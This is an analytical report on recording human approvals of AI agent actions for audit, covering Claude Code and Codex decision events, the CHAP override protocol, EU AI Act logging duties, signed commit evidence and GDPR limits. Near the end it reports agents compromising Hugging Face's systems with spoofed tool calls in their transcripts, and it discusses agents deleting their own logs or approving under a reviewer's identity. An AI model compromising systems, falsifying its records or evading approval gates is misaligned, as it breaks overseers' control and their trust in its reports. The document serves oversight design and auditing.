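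SyFI TraceLab, at the University of Washington, had this problem with traces from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its normalised data do not retain approval events, so the best available way to estimate the wait for approval is to subtract the command's running time from the total time for the tool call. The remainder is an upper bound, because it also includes delays from scheduling and starting the command. For the rejection email, this method would usefully show that the reviewer took at most six seconds, but a remainder of ten minutes would show almost nothing about how long the reviewer took.

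### Adding what the conventions lack

Supporters of OpenTelemetry can reply that none of this requires new conventions. Software can attach any attribute to a span, so a firm that wants a field for the reviewer can add one, and several products already do something similar.

Waxell's *MCP Span Attributes Reference* lists custom attributes for approvals and for policy decisions, including the reason for a decision and the rules that matched. (MCP is a protocol that connects agents to tools.) core0-io's *Traces*, the documentation of a small project, lists an attribute called `nio.guard.decision` with the values `allow`, `deny`, `confirm_allowed` and `confirm_denied`. The two "confirm" values presumably mean that someone answered a prompt, which would distinguish reviewed actions from those that passed automatically. However, the project records this attribute on only one of the three agent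 platforms it supports.

The reply is right that a firm that wants good evidence can already record approvals with today's tools. This works less well for an outsider who has to read logs from many firms. Waxell's policy values are `allow`, `block`, `warn` and `throttle`, and a call goes ahead under three of the four. To count the actions that went ahead, an auditor would need a different query for each product and would have to trust each vendor's description of its own terms. Also, if the sampler drops a span, its custom attributes are lost, including the reviewer's name.

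### What coding agents record about decisions

Coding agents write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, and they often ask the developer for permission first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, emits an event called `claude_code.tool_decision` for each permission decision. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, the event contains the time, the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. The event that reports the tool's result has the same identifier, so an outsider can match a decision to what then ran, a link that OpenTelemetry's general conventions lack.

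The source has six possible values.

| Recorded source | What happened | Did a person decide on this call? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `config` | Settings, a rule, company policy, the permission mode or an earlier grant decided without a prompt, or the prompt failed | No |
| `hook` | A program that the firm attached to the permission step returned the decision | Depends on the program |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "yes" and asked not to see the question again | Yes in an interactive session, otherwise perhaps not |
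| `user_temporary` | The user chose "yes" for one call or, for some file prompts, for the rest of the session | Yes in an interactive session, otherwise perhaps not |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "no" | Yes in an interactive session, otherwise perhaps not |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt or interrupted the agent | Not by answering, but the agent treats it as a refusal |

In an interactive session, where a developer types into Claude Code directly, the event does distinguish a person's answer from an automatic decision. But it records the same value, `config`, whether the automatic decision came from a company policy written by an administrator, a permission the developer gave earlier or Anthropic's treatment of the tool as inherently safe. An outsider would want to know which applied, because a policy or earlier permission involved some human judgement, while a default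 setting may have involved none from anyone at the firm.

In other sessions, the log doesn't distinguish the person's answer either. Firms can build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit that, according to Anthropic, emits the same data because it runs the same program underneath. In these sessions, and in sessions without an interactive user, the log records the same source for a later call that matches an earlier permission as it does for the original choice.

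Suppose the employer had built its recruitment agent with this kit. The reviewer approves one rejection email and asks not to be prompted again, and the agent then sends 399 more. The log would contain 400 decisions with the source `user_permanent`. In an interactive session, the same actions would produce one `user_permanent` and 399 `config`. An auditor who counted every source that begins with "user" would find 400 human approvals in the first log and one in the second, although the reviewer looked at only one email in both cases.

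It may be possible to tell them apart by how long a tool call waits for permission. Claude Code includes this wait in the total for the tool's main span, but can also record it in a separate span, which Fiddler, a monitoring software vendor, notes contains the user's decision. A wait of a few milliseconds would suggest that the approval came from a stored permission. Tracing in Claude Code is a beta feature and off by default, so many firms won't have these spans. It would be simpler if each automatic approval included a reference to the choice that authorised it, but the documented event has no attribute for one.

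The value `hook` is ambiguous in a different way, because a hook can be a fixed script, a call to a language model or a web request to another system. If the employer connected its approval screen through such a request, both a careful decision by a named reviewer and the verdict of a second model could appear as `hook`. The outsider would need the approval screen's own log to tell which it was.

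Anthropic uses the same six values in Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a `codex.tool_decision` event in Codex that records whether a call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Two source values are too few because a user can approve a command for the rest of a session. Codex must then attribute later calls to either the user or the configuration, and either label hides information an auditor would want. The event that opens a Codex session does include the approval policy in force, which would help an auditor interpret decisions attributed to the configuration.

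Claude Code also logs changes of permission mode, such as a switch to `bypassPermissions`. An outsider who saw that switch just before a run of `config` approvals could probably tell why no one had looked at them.

The identity in these events also needs checking, because it may not be the reviewer's. Anthropic describes the events as "the audit data source for Claude Code activity", and with a Claude account they contain the developer's email address. If the firm connects with a bare access key or through certain cloud providers, they contain only identifiers for the installation and the session unless the firm adds a name. In either case, the identity belongs to whoever started or signed in to the session. For a developer at a keyboard, that person is also the reviewer, but a recruitment agent might run all day under one account while five people take turns at the approval screen.

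By default the events leave out what the agent proposed to do. When a firm turns on tool details, the result event includes the arguments but truncates any value longer than 512 characters, so the end of a long rejection email would be lost. The event's documented attributes don't include what the prompt displayed to the user or the reason for the decision.

A developer under oversight can also turn off the export of events unless an administrator has locked that setting, and the firm's monitoring system then receives nothing. Each event has a sequence number that counts up while the program runs, so a gap can reveal a record lost in the middle of a run. The numbering offers little protection against someone who deletes an event and renumbers the rest. A hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before, would make that change detectable.

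An auditor could use the call's identifier to find the surrounding conversation in the session transcript on the developer's machine. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, so applicant 4471 would have to complain before then.

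## Recording changes, overrides and shifts of authority

A coding agent's log can record "accept" or "reject", but reviewers often change an action before approving it. The reviewer of applicant 4471 might find the rejection email too harsh, rewrite a paragraph and then release it. Logging "accept" would hide the change, and logging "reject" would suggest that the applicant never got an email.

Two proposals from 2026 would record more of what the reviewer did. One, a protocol with working code, keeps the reviewer's edits and reasons. The other, a logging schema, also records who had the authority to decide and whether the person and the system understood each other.

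### The parts of an override

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), describes a shared message format for people and agents who work on the same tasks. The three writers work at Brightbeam AI, which publishes the specification and the code. Under CHAP, people and agents normally send their messages to a Coordinator, a program that checks whether the sender has the authority to make the request. If so, the Coordinator acts on the message and logs it. It should do both in one step, so that no task can move forward without a log entry.

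CHAP has a small core and optional extensions called profiles. The review profile has separate messages for approving, rejecting, abstaining, escalating to someone else and overriding. CHAP uses "override" only for the approval of a changed version, whereas the word usually also covers refusing or stopping an action. Each override produces an override artefact, a record attached to the task. For a softened rejection email, it might look like this:

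| Part | What it contains | For applicant 4471 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original version | The kind of document and a hash of its content | A hash of the agent's draft email |
| Structured difference | A list of edits, each with its place in the document | Replace paragraph 2 with "We enjoyed reading your application, but we can't take it further" |
| Result | The version the reviewer approved | The whole softened email |
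| Reviewer | An identifier for the person | The recruiter's work account |
| Reason | Free text | "Needlessly blunt" |
| Tags | Short labels that software can count | `tone-softened` |
| Policy references | The rules that applied, with their versions | The employer's guide to applicant letters, version 3 |
| Time | A timestamp | 10:18:30 |

The structured difference uses JSON Patch, an existing standard for describing edits to structured data. A "replace" edit records the location and the new text but not the old text. Shahid and colleagues say the artefact should preserve a snapshot of the original, but their main example contains only its hash. An email cannot be recovered from its hash, so an outsider with only that record could read what the reviewer wrote but not what the agent had written. The employer therefore also has to keep the draft, and the outsider can use the hash to confirm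 that it is the one the reviewer changed. Several of the paper's later examples include the old text in each edit, which is more convenient.

The override artefact has only one timestamp, but the request for review is a separate message with its own timestamp, so an outsider could calculate the review latency from the two. The artefact doesn't record the context shown to the reviewer. An agent's draft can cite the documents and tool results behind it, with their hashes, but these citations only record what the agent had, which may differ from what the reviewer saw.

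CHAP also gives each item an optional identifier that stays the same through every revision. If the employer realised a week later that applicant 4471 did have a driving licence, it could send an invitation that replaced the rejection under the same identifier. An outsider could then identify the draft, the softened email and the invitation as three versions of one decision. Without the identifier, the invitation might look like a decision about a new application.

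### Refining a decision or replacing it

The override artefact also has an optional flag, `intent_preserved`. It is "true" if the reviewer kept the agent's decision but expressed it differently, and "false" if the reviewer substituted another decision.

The flag should be true if the reviewer only softens the rejection, because applicant 4471 still doesn't get an interview, and false if the reviewer turns the email into an invitation to interview. Both overrides consist of an original, a list of edits and a result, so their structure doesn't distinguish them. The amount of editing doesn't either, because a kinder rejection might replace every sentence in the draft, while deleting "not" from "we will not be inviting you to interview" reverses the outcome.

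Shahid and colleagues introduced the flag mainly so that firms could learn from their reviewers' edits. If reviewers softened many emails, that would suggest the agent decides correctly but writes badly, and a better letter template might fix the problem. If they changed many rejections to invitations, the scoring would need attention. An outsider can also use the flag to judge whether a reviewer is able to disagree with the agent. A reviewer who sometimes replaces the agent's decision evidently can, but one who only ever corrects the tone may not be reviewing the decision at all.

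The paper doesn't specify who sets the flag. In its examples, the flag appears next to the reason in the reviewer's message, so either the reviewer sets it or the approval screen fills it in. The specification calls the flag informational and doesn't constrain its meaning. The Coordinator therefore has no rule for checking it.

The flag's value is debatable even in the paper's own examples. In one, a lawyer doubles a liability cap from 12 months of fees to 24, and the flag is false, which seems right. In another, a developer downgrades a code-review bot's comment from "warning" to "info", explaining that the finding was a false positive. The flag there is true, although the developer seems to have disagreed with the bot about whether there was a problem. The flag is also true in the main example of an override, where a support worker makes an email to a customer warmer and adds that she has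 requested a goodwill credit. Offering the customer money, however, looks like a new decision.

The people who set the flag may also have reasons to prefer one answer. An employer may prefer "true" if it wants to show that its agent is accurate, or "false" if it wants to show that its reviewers are independent. A busy reviewer will probably leave the default selected. CHAP's optional signing profile can prove which account sent the flag, but not that the flag is correct. Shahid and colleagues expressly state that the protocol does not defend against participants who lie within the schema, such as a person who approves without reading.

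An outsider can still check the flag if the employer has kept both versions. An auditor could take fifty overrides at random, have someone compare the versions without seeing the flag, and count how often that person's judgment differs from the flag. If the tool call had a separate parameter for the outcome, with values such as "reject" and "interview", the gate could detect a change in that parameter and set the flag automatically. A free-text email has no such parameter. Until someone has checked the flag against a sample of overrides, it is best used to choose which overrides to read.

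### Changes in who decides

CHAP also records some changes of authority. Its handoff messages transfer a task from one reviewer to another, for example at the end of a shift. Its deliberation messages record each person's vote when a decision exceeds one reviewer's authority. When an agent abstains, the log includes a message with a category such as "insufficient evidence", so an outsider can distinguish the abstention from a failure or a timeout.

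Three operating modes determine how much an agent may do. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, it can deliver the output, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the employer's policy determines which results a person reviews, and the paper's sample policy lets some through with a spot check or no review. Suppose approvals for the recruitment agent stop on 3 March. If the log showed a switch from trial to production that day, an outsider would know that the employer had chosen to review less. Without that entry, the outsider might suspect that somebody had bypassed the gate.

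### What Brightbeam has built

CHAP is a public draft, currently at version 0.2. Brightbeam has published implementations in TypeScript and Python. Both cover all 39 of the protocol's operations and pass the same tests. This shows that the specification is precise enough for two programs to exchange messages. It is weaker evidence that an outside team could implement the protocol from the text, and Shahid and colleagues want an independent team to write a third implementation. They also say that tests with deliberately invalid input still need work.

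None of this tests whether the records help anyone oversee an agent. The paper lists pilots and comparative studies as future work. Its twelve scenarios are illustrations, and the figures in some of them, such as the 31 false positives that a developer's log reveals, are not measurements.

A firm could also claim CHAP's lowest level of conformity without recording any overrides, because the review profile isn't included until the next level. An outsider who hears that an employer "uses CHAP" should therefore ask which profiles it has turned on. The CHAP paper doesn't claim that any profile satisfies the AI Act, and leaves that question to firms and their regulators.

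### The interaction-trace schema

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a schema that covers more of the relationship between people and the system. Its abstract names six things to record but doesn't define them. Going by the terms' ordinary meaning and their use in related research, they would amount to something like this for the recruitment agent:

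- **Authority transitions** are changes in who or what may decide. One occurs if a manager lets the agent send rejections below a certain score without approval.
- **Declared versus observed role** compares what the employer says the system does with what it does in practice. The employer might describe the agent as a tool that advises recruiters. If the recruiters approve 998 of its 1,000 proposed rejections within seconds, the agent is arguably making the decisions.
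- **Oversight checkpoints** are the points at which a person should check the work, such as the approval gate.
- **Repair episodes** are exchanges in which someone notices a misunderstanding and corrects it. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) takes the term from conversation analysis, where it covers trouble with speaking, hearing or understanding. The reviewer might notice that the agent had missed the driving licence on page two of the CV and tell it to read the file again.
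- **Grounding signals** are evidence that both sides share an understanding of the task. Before approving, the reviewer might ask which kind of licence the agent had looked for.
- **Final decision ownership** identifies who answers for the outcome. That could be the head of recruitment, even if a temporary worker clicked "approve".

The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The synthetic workflow can show how someone would fill in the fields, but not how often those fields would reveal real failures, because its failures are invented.

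In *Moffatt*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024, an airline's website chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but another page on the site said he couldn't. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The case fits two of the six items well. The chatbot's observed role was to tell customers what the airline would do, whatever role the airline had declared for it, and the dispute was largely about who owned its answer.

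The case is weaker support for the whole schema. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and won without any log of grounding or repair. The chatbot answered him directly, so there was no approval to record. The case also concerned liability to a customer under Canadian law, not what Article 12 requires a provider to log.

Logs may matter more when liability is less clear. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for handling harm caused by agents, treats adequate logging as part of reasonable agent design. In its example of high-risk hiring, the same log could support the explanation owed to an applicant and show whether the employer had met its duties.

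### Whether system logs are enough for Article 12

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Article 12 sets three purposes for logs, which concern risks, monitoring by the provider and monitoring by the deployer. The paper claims that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, rather than from a single bad output. It concludes that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors can't serve Article 12's purposes because they don't reveal those failures.

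*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) independently makes much the same criticism of agent projects' records as TinyFish makes of OpenTelemetry's conventions. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message or who could retract it.

Deriving a legal duty from this is harder. A duty to make the system traceable doesn't require the log to show every cause of failure, such as human inattention. The Act deals with human oversight mainly in Articles 14 and 26.

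*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to record under Article 12, but considers Article 14, on human oversight, the "stronger anchor" for richer records. A log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that someone could have overseen a particular decision. The paper adds that even a well-structured record would only help to show compliance with Article 14 and would not itself fulfil the duty.

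Article 14 is a better basis for recording overrides, because it requires that people can override the system. *SARC* (2026), a design for building such rules into agents, translates the article into a gate for large purchase orders. An operator approves, denies or modifies each order within a set time, and the system denies it if nobody answers. A record that a reviewer changed applicant 4471's rejection to an invitation would be more convincing evidence that people can override the system than a working "refuse" button, but Article 14 doesn't require such a record.

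People who build compliance tools don't agree on a list either. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that uses AI to look for gaps in firms' compliance with the Act, treats six other fields as mandatory in a log: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. The Act prescribes neither these fields nor the six items in the interaction-trace schema. An ordinary system log could contain all of the fields and none of the items, though the operator's identifier might hint at ownership.

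The objection is stronger against some items than others. When a manager lets the agent reject low scores without approval, the system behaves differently from then on. Even someone who thinks Article 12 covers only the system's functioning could accept that this change belongs in the log. The same goes for an oversight checkpoint if it is part of the product. Grounding and repair are about what the reviewer understood, and it's hard to read the wording of Article 12 as creating a duty to log that.

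### What a gate can record without judgement

Some of the six items are also much easier to record than others. An approval gate can store events, such as a click or a changed permission, but someone often has to interpret them.

| Item | What software can record | What someone has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority transitions | Changed permissions, handovers, escalations | Whether authority shifted informally, as when reviewers stop questioning the agent |
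| Declared versus observed role | The written description; rates of approval and change; latencies | What role those figures add up to |
| Oversight checkpoints | The request, the decision and their times | Whether the check had any substance |
| Repair episodes | Edits, questions, repeated proposals | Whether a misunderstanding occurred and whether the exchange fixed it |
| Grounding signals | Documents opened, questions asked, confirmations | Whether the reviewer understood the case |
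| Final decision ownership | The account that released the action; the owner the employer named | Whether that person had real authority |

The figures for the observed role need especially careful interpretation. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the delegation people intend and the delegation their actions show. It suggests that someone who delegates a lot of work but steps in promptly when it goes wrong may be a better overseer than someone who delegates little and inspects none of it. A high approval rate therefore doesn't settle what role the agent has; the auditor also needs to know how many of the approved proposals were wrong.

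Counts of repairs can mislead too. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and AI models worked in pairs on a building task. The helper could see what its partner was building in some pairs but not in others. Pairs without this shared view made fewer repairs, and the number fell over time, probably because nothing they could see revealed the errors. The researchers had expected these pairs to ask for more clarification and make more repairs to compensate.

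The reviewer of applicant 4471 is in a similar position, with a summary but no CV. A month without repairs would therefore be as ambiguous as a month without interventions. If the log also recorded whether each reviewer had opened the CV, an outsider would at least know whether the reviewers could have noticed mistakes.

Software can't always supply these judgements by labelling events. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) describes a method for labelling the steps in agents' logs. When a customer replies to an agent, the reply might supply a missing detail, choose between options or authorise a change, and the log often doesn't show which. The method therefore uses one label for all three, and *Canonical Procedural Actions* warns that this label can't establish that the customer gave explicit authorisation. Another label has "authorized" in its name, but the paper describes it as an annotation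 decision, not a finding that anyone complied with a policy.

A log of human review would be easier to trust if it kept judgements separate from events. The entry could include the time of the click and the changed text, recorded at the time of the review. An opinion that the reviewer had "refined" the decision, or that an exchange was a "repair", could go in a separate field, with the date and the name of the person or program that formed it. An auditor who later disagreed could then replace the opinion without changing the record of what the reviewer did.

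## Linking an approval to its outcome in software development

Few documents require a log to identify who approved an agent's action, but the AI Security Verification Standard does. Its publisher, OWASP, is a non-profit foundation that provides free guidance on software security. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) quotes the standard's requirement 12.4.2, under which the audit log for "security-critical proactive actions" must capture the approver's identity, a timestamp, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision.

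For applicant 4471, the required record would contain the recruiter's account, the timestamp 10:15:06, the full email and the decision "approved". The requirement omits the context shown to the reviewer, and one timestamp isn't enough to calculate the review latency. It also doesn't specify that the approver must be a person.

The employer might not have to log the rejection. "Proactive" seems to mean that the agent acts on its own initiative, which it does here, but a rejection email is hardly critical to the security of the employer's systems. The requirement more naturally covers an agent that gives someone access to a database.

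Version 1.0, the current stable version of the standard, assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. Firms choose their own target level, and OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. If requirement 12.4.2 belongs to Level 3, a firm that aims for Level 2 does not have to meet it.

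An earlier draft, which survives in a Japanese translation as *C13 監視、ログ記録、異常検出 (Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection)*, put a similar requirement at Level 3. This is weak evidence of the level in version 1.0, because the project reorganised its logging requirements between the two. For example, *feat(C12): consolidate logging requirements from all chapters into C12* (RicoKomenda, 2026) moved twelve of them into one chapter, including one on logging override commands. An auditor should look up the level in version 1.0. OWASP also advises citing the version with the requirement number, as in "v1.0-C12.4.2", because a later version may give the same number to a different requirement.

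The draft required both approval and an audit trail, but 12.4.2 covers only the log. Beard, who works for LRQA, a company that sells AI security testing, writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard's chapter on agents deals with human approval for high-impact actions. An auditor would want to check both chapters, because a field for the approver is of little use if no action requires approval.

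### Tying agent sessions to a commit

Requirement 12.4.2 doesn't link the approval to what the firm then released. This link is easier to make in programming because programmers already keep a precise history of their code. They usually use Git, which saves changes in commits and identifies each commit by a hash. If someone changes one line after a review, the new commit has a different hash.

A commit records an author, but not which model wrote the code, what instructions the model had or whether a person checked the result. This matters more as agents write more of the code. Kainan and Hershman cite an April 2026 post in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. An outsider would need records of those approvals to check that engineers approve the code.

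Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement, called agentic process evidence, that links each commit to the agent sessions behind it. Both work at JFrog, which sells systems for storing and distributing software. Their design needs a registry to store the logs and statements, and their examples use JFrog's registry. The statement uses an existing open format, so a firm could choose another registry, but JFrog would probably benefit if the design were widely adopted.

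The paper reports no system in operation. Its examples illustrate the format and do not come from a real project.

The proposed process has four steps:

1. While the agent works, recording software logs each session, including the prompts, the agent's reasoning, its replies, and its tool calls with their arguments and results.
2. Once the commit exists, the software uploads the session logs to the registry.
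3. It then creates a statement containing the commit's identifier and the location and hash of each log. The statement also names the models, the accountable owner and any reviewers, and gives the start and end times.
4. The software signs the statement and uploads it too.

The statement has to come last because the commit has no identifier when the first session starts. If someone edits a log, its hash no longer matches the one in the statement. If someone edits the statement, the signature check fails. Neither check prevents anyone from deleting the records.

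Developers often tidy their commits before adding them to the main version of the code, and each rewrite produces a new identifier. Kainan and Hershman suggest creating the statement only after the commit has reached the main version. In their main example, however, the commit is still waiting for review and has not reached the main version. If a developer rewrote it after the review, the firm would release a commit with a different identifier from the one the reviewer approved. An auditor would then need either a record linking the two identifiers or a new approval.

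### A gate that refuses commits without a statement

Before the firm releases the code, a deployment gate gets the commit's identifier independently and fetches the matching statement from the registry. It checks that an authorised signer signed the statement and that every log still matches its hash. It then applies the firm's rules, which might require a named reviewer. If the statement is missing or fails a check, the gate blocks the release.

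This gate reveals a missing record immediately, as long as there is no other route to release. With ordinary logs, a missing record may go unnoticed until someone investigates. The gate has to report a failure when it finds no statement, because the code-hosting service GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its result is "skipped" or "neutral".

The gate can't detect a session that the recording software missed. If a developer used four agent sessions, one of them on a computer without the recording software, the statement would list only three logs, the signature would be valid and the commit would pass. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't prove that the record is complete or that its claims are true.

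The paper also proposes having a second AI model read the session logs and judge whether the agent followed the firm's written policies. This could direct people to the cases that most need attention, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the design. An outsider should count the model's verdict as a decision by another model, not as human review.

### An owner who reviews her own commit

In the paper's human-in-the-loop example, a developer named Ada (ada@myorg.com) asks a coding agent to limit how often other programs can send requests to a company's ordering system. Three sessions lead to one commit, which is ready 19 minutes and 42 seconds after the first session starts. The recording software creates the statement 18 seconds later, which lists Ada as the owner and only reviewer.

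The general format requires an owner and makes reviewers optional. The version for human-in-the-loop development also requires a reviewer, but describes that person as "the same developer". The paper's four examples use the owner and reviewer fields differently.

| Example | Owner | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop development | Ada, the developer accountable for the commit | Ada |
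| Autonomous development | Ada, as the identity the agent runs under | None |
| Code review by an agent | The address of the team that runs the review platform | None |
| Customer support by an agent | The address of the support platform | None |

If the signing key is safe, an auditor could conclude from the first statement that the firm's software named Ada as owner and reviewer of this exact commit, and that nobody has changed the statement since. The firm could not easily claim later that someone else was responsible. The auditor would also know whom to interview and which sessions to ask about.

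The auditor could not conclude that Ada had read the code. The statement has no field for her verdict, the time of her review or what she looked at. Its result, "COMPLETED", means only that the commit is ready for the next review. Ada could have spent at most 19 minutes and 42 seconds reviewing before the commit, and the agent was working for some of that time. The sample session log doesn't include a review event either.

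The paper doesn't explain how the recording software detects that Ada reviewed anything. A firm could set the software to copy the owner's name into the reviewer field every time. The commit doesn't prove that a human made a decision either, because the developer in this example may let the agent make the commit.

The statement doesn't show that anyone independent checked the code. Ada's review would still be human oversight, since the agent wrote the code. But a colleague would be more likely than Ada to notice that she had misunderstood the task. A colleague may still review this commit before it is merged into the main version, but that review would need its own record.

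The gate could reject any commit whose owner is also its only reviewer. The rule would be easy to write because it compares two fields. It would block Ada's commit, but it wouldn't stop a colleague from approving it without reading it.

An auditor would also need to see the gate's rules from the day of the release, because the statement alone doesn't show whether the firm required a review. Both development examples have the same process type, "code-development". If the software left out Ada's name as reviewer, the statement would still be valid in the general format and would look like a record of autonomous work.

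Only one of the four process statements has the result "APPROVED", and it comes from the code-review agent, which had no human reviewer. An auditor who counted approvals by searching for that word would include the agent's verdict and miss Ada's review.

Ada's record seems to meet only part of requirement 12.4.2, which Kainan and Hershman quote in their survey of related rules. The statement identifies her, and the session logs contain the parameters of the agent's tool calls, but the time and outcome of her decision are missing. The format allows custom fields, so a firm could add both.

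### Decisions that don't produce a commit

The customer-support example is closer to the case of applicant 4471, because an agent refuses a refund after 17 seconds with no person involved. There is no commit, so the statement refers to the agent's session log. An outsider could check that nobody had altered the log, but would need another record to confirm what the customer was told.

For the recruitment agent, the statement could refer to a hash of the final email. The approval gate would compute the hash after the reviewer's last edit, and the mail server would send the email only if its hash matched. The employer would need the statement before the email is sent, because an email takes effect on sending, whereas code can wait between its commit and its release.

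### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can change files may be able to change its own log if the log is among them. Even without bad intent, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs because they look unimportant.

The agent's own transcript can also be wrong even if nobody edits it afterwards, so it may be poor evidence of which actions took place. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman report that an outside review of the incident found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

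The proposed design keeps the log store and the signing key outside the tools the agent can call. For IT systems in general, GovTech's *Logging and Monitoring*, a set of controls from Singapore's government technology agency, similarly recommends storing logs in a different system from the one that generated them and sending them there as soon as possible. Sending them promptly leaves less time for anyone to tamper with an entry, but it doesn't correct an entry that was already false when it left the agent.

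Where the recording takes place therefore also matters. Kainan and Hershman would let firms copy the transcript kept by the agent's surrounding software, or record calls through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes calls along. If a tool call appeared in the transcript but not in the proxy's record, an auditor would have reason to doubt that the call took place. However, the agent might have reached the tool by a route that bypassed the proxy.

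If the recruitment agent writes "reviewer approved" in its own log, the entry is only the agent's claim. The approval application should record the click and send the record to a store the agent can't write to. The agent must also be unable to click "approve" or use the reviewer's account.

That is harder to ensure for a coding agent, which often runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. In the autonomous example, the agent runs under Ada's identity, so an approval from ada@myorg.com could come from Ada or from the agent, unless approving requires an action the agent can't perform, such as touching a physical security key.

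The firm's administrators may still have access to a record that the agent can't reach. In this design, someone with the signing key could create a false statement that passes the gate. An external body would want to know who holds the key, and whether any of those people also approve the agent's work.

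## One company's logging system and the privacy of reviewers

Few accounts describe what it takes a firm to set up logging for the AI Act. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) does so for an AI startup whose software helps train and guide industrial workers. The startup has about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products is high-risk, so Article 12 doesn't bind the company, but its leadership wanted to prepare in case a later product is.

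Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer as well as a researcher, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no tie to the company, supervised the study. They drew 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them and ranking the ideas by impact and effort. The study then followed three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks.

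One task was to install Langfuse, an open-source tool that records an AI system's inputs, outputs, delays and costs. It took two developers two working days, or about 32 person-hours. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. The team had wanted such a tool anyway, since customers who reported errors often described them incompletely, and one engineer said that "now we can trace exactly what happened."

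The company set up Langfuse to record use by "tenant", meaning the customer organisation, so when several people at one customer use the software, an outsider can't tell which of them checked a given result. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos count this as a gap under Article 12(3)(d). But the duty to name the people who verified a result applies only to remote biometric identification systems, so the company could probably leave the gap open even if it later sold another kind of high-risk product.

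To close it, the company would have to change both how users sign in and how the log is built. The study doesn't estimate how much work that would take. The 32 hours are the time one small firm spent installing an existing tool for tracing a model. A record like the one for applicant 4471 would take longer, because someone would also have to build the approval gate's log and capture what the reviewer saw.

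The gap may reflect what the workshop participants valued. They rated logging as high-impact because it would help them find faults, and they gave low ratings to paperwork that mainly serves auditors. A reviewer's identity rarely explains why a model gave a bad answer, so a team that builds a log for its own use has little reason to record it. The company's first planned step for human oversight was a document with screenshots and workflow diagrams, which would show how the product lets people check results but not whether anyone had checked them.

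Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos add that recording individual users might conflict with data privacy. They don't develop the point, but the concern applies to every log field that describes a reviewer.

### What the GDPR asks of the record

An outsider checking the review of applicant 4471 needs data about both the applicant and the recruiter, including the six seconds the recruiter spent on the review. The employer could use the same figure to rank its recruiters by speed.

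The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both people. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who had been both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank asked which of its staff had looked at his data, when and why. The bank explained the reasons but refused to give the names. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that he had a right to the dates and purposes, but not to the names unless they were essential for exercising his own rights. Even then, the employees' rights had to be taken into account. If he doubted the bank's explanation, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs.

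By the same reasoning, applicant 4471 could probably find out when a recruiter looked at the file and for what purpose, but not who the recruiter was. The applicant might also get to read the recruiter's comments. The Court of Justice repeated that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, so a reason such as "seems unreliable" is the applicant's data as well as the recruiter's. Reviewers should know this before they fill in a free-text field.

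Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose (as quoted in *Data Protection Principles* by the IDPC, the Maltese regulator). The word "adequate" can require recording more, although people usually quote the principle as a reason to record less. For example, a log with the recruiter's name and the time of the decision, but not the time of the request, holds personal data and still can't show how long the review took.

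Outside biometrics, the AI Act doesn't expressly require logs to include the reviewer's name or the review latency, so the employer can't simply cite a legal duty to record them. It has to justify each field by its purpose, which it could do by identifying which of an outsider's questions the field helps to answer. The time of the request helps to answer such questions, but a record of the reviewer's keystrokes or location almost certainly doesn't.

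Article 88 of the GDPR lets countries set more specific rules on employees' data, so the answer can also differ between them. The closest case to review latency comes from France. In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over the handheld scanners its workers use (*Employee monitoring*, 2024). One indicator, called "Stow Machine Gun", flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that haste causes mistakes. Two others recorded pauses, and CNIL found all three unlawful. It also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days, when real-time data and weekly statistics would have been enough to run the warehouse and assess staff.

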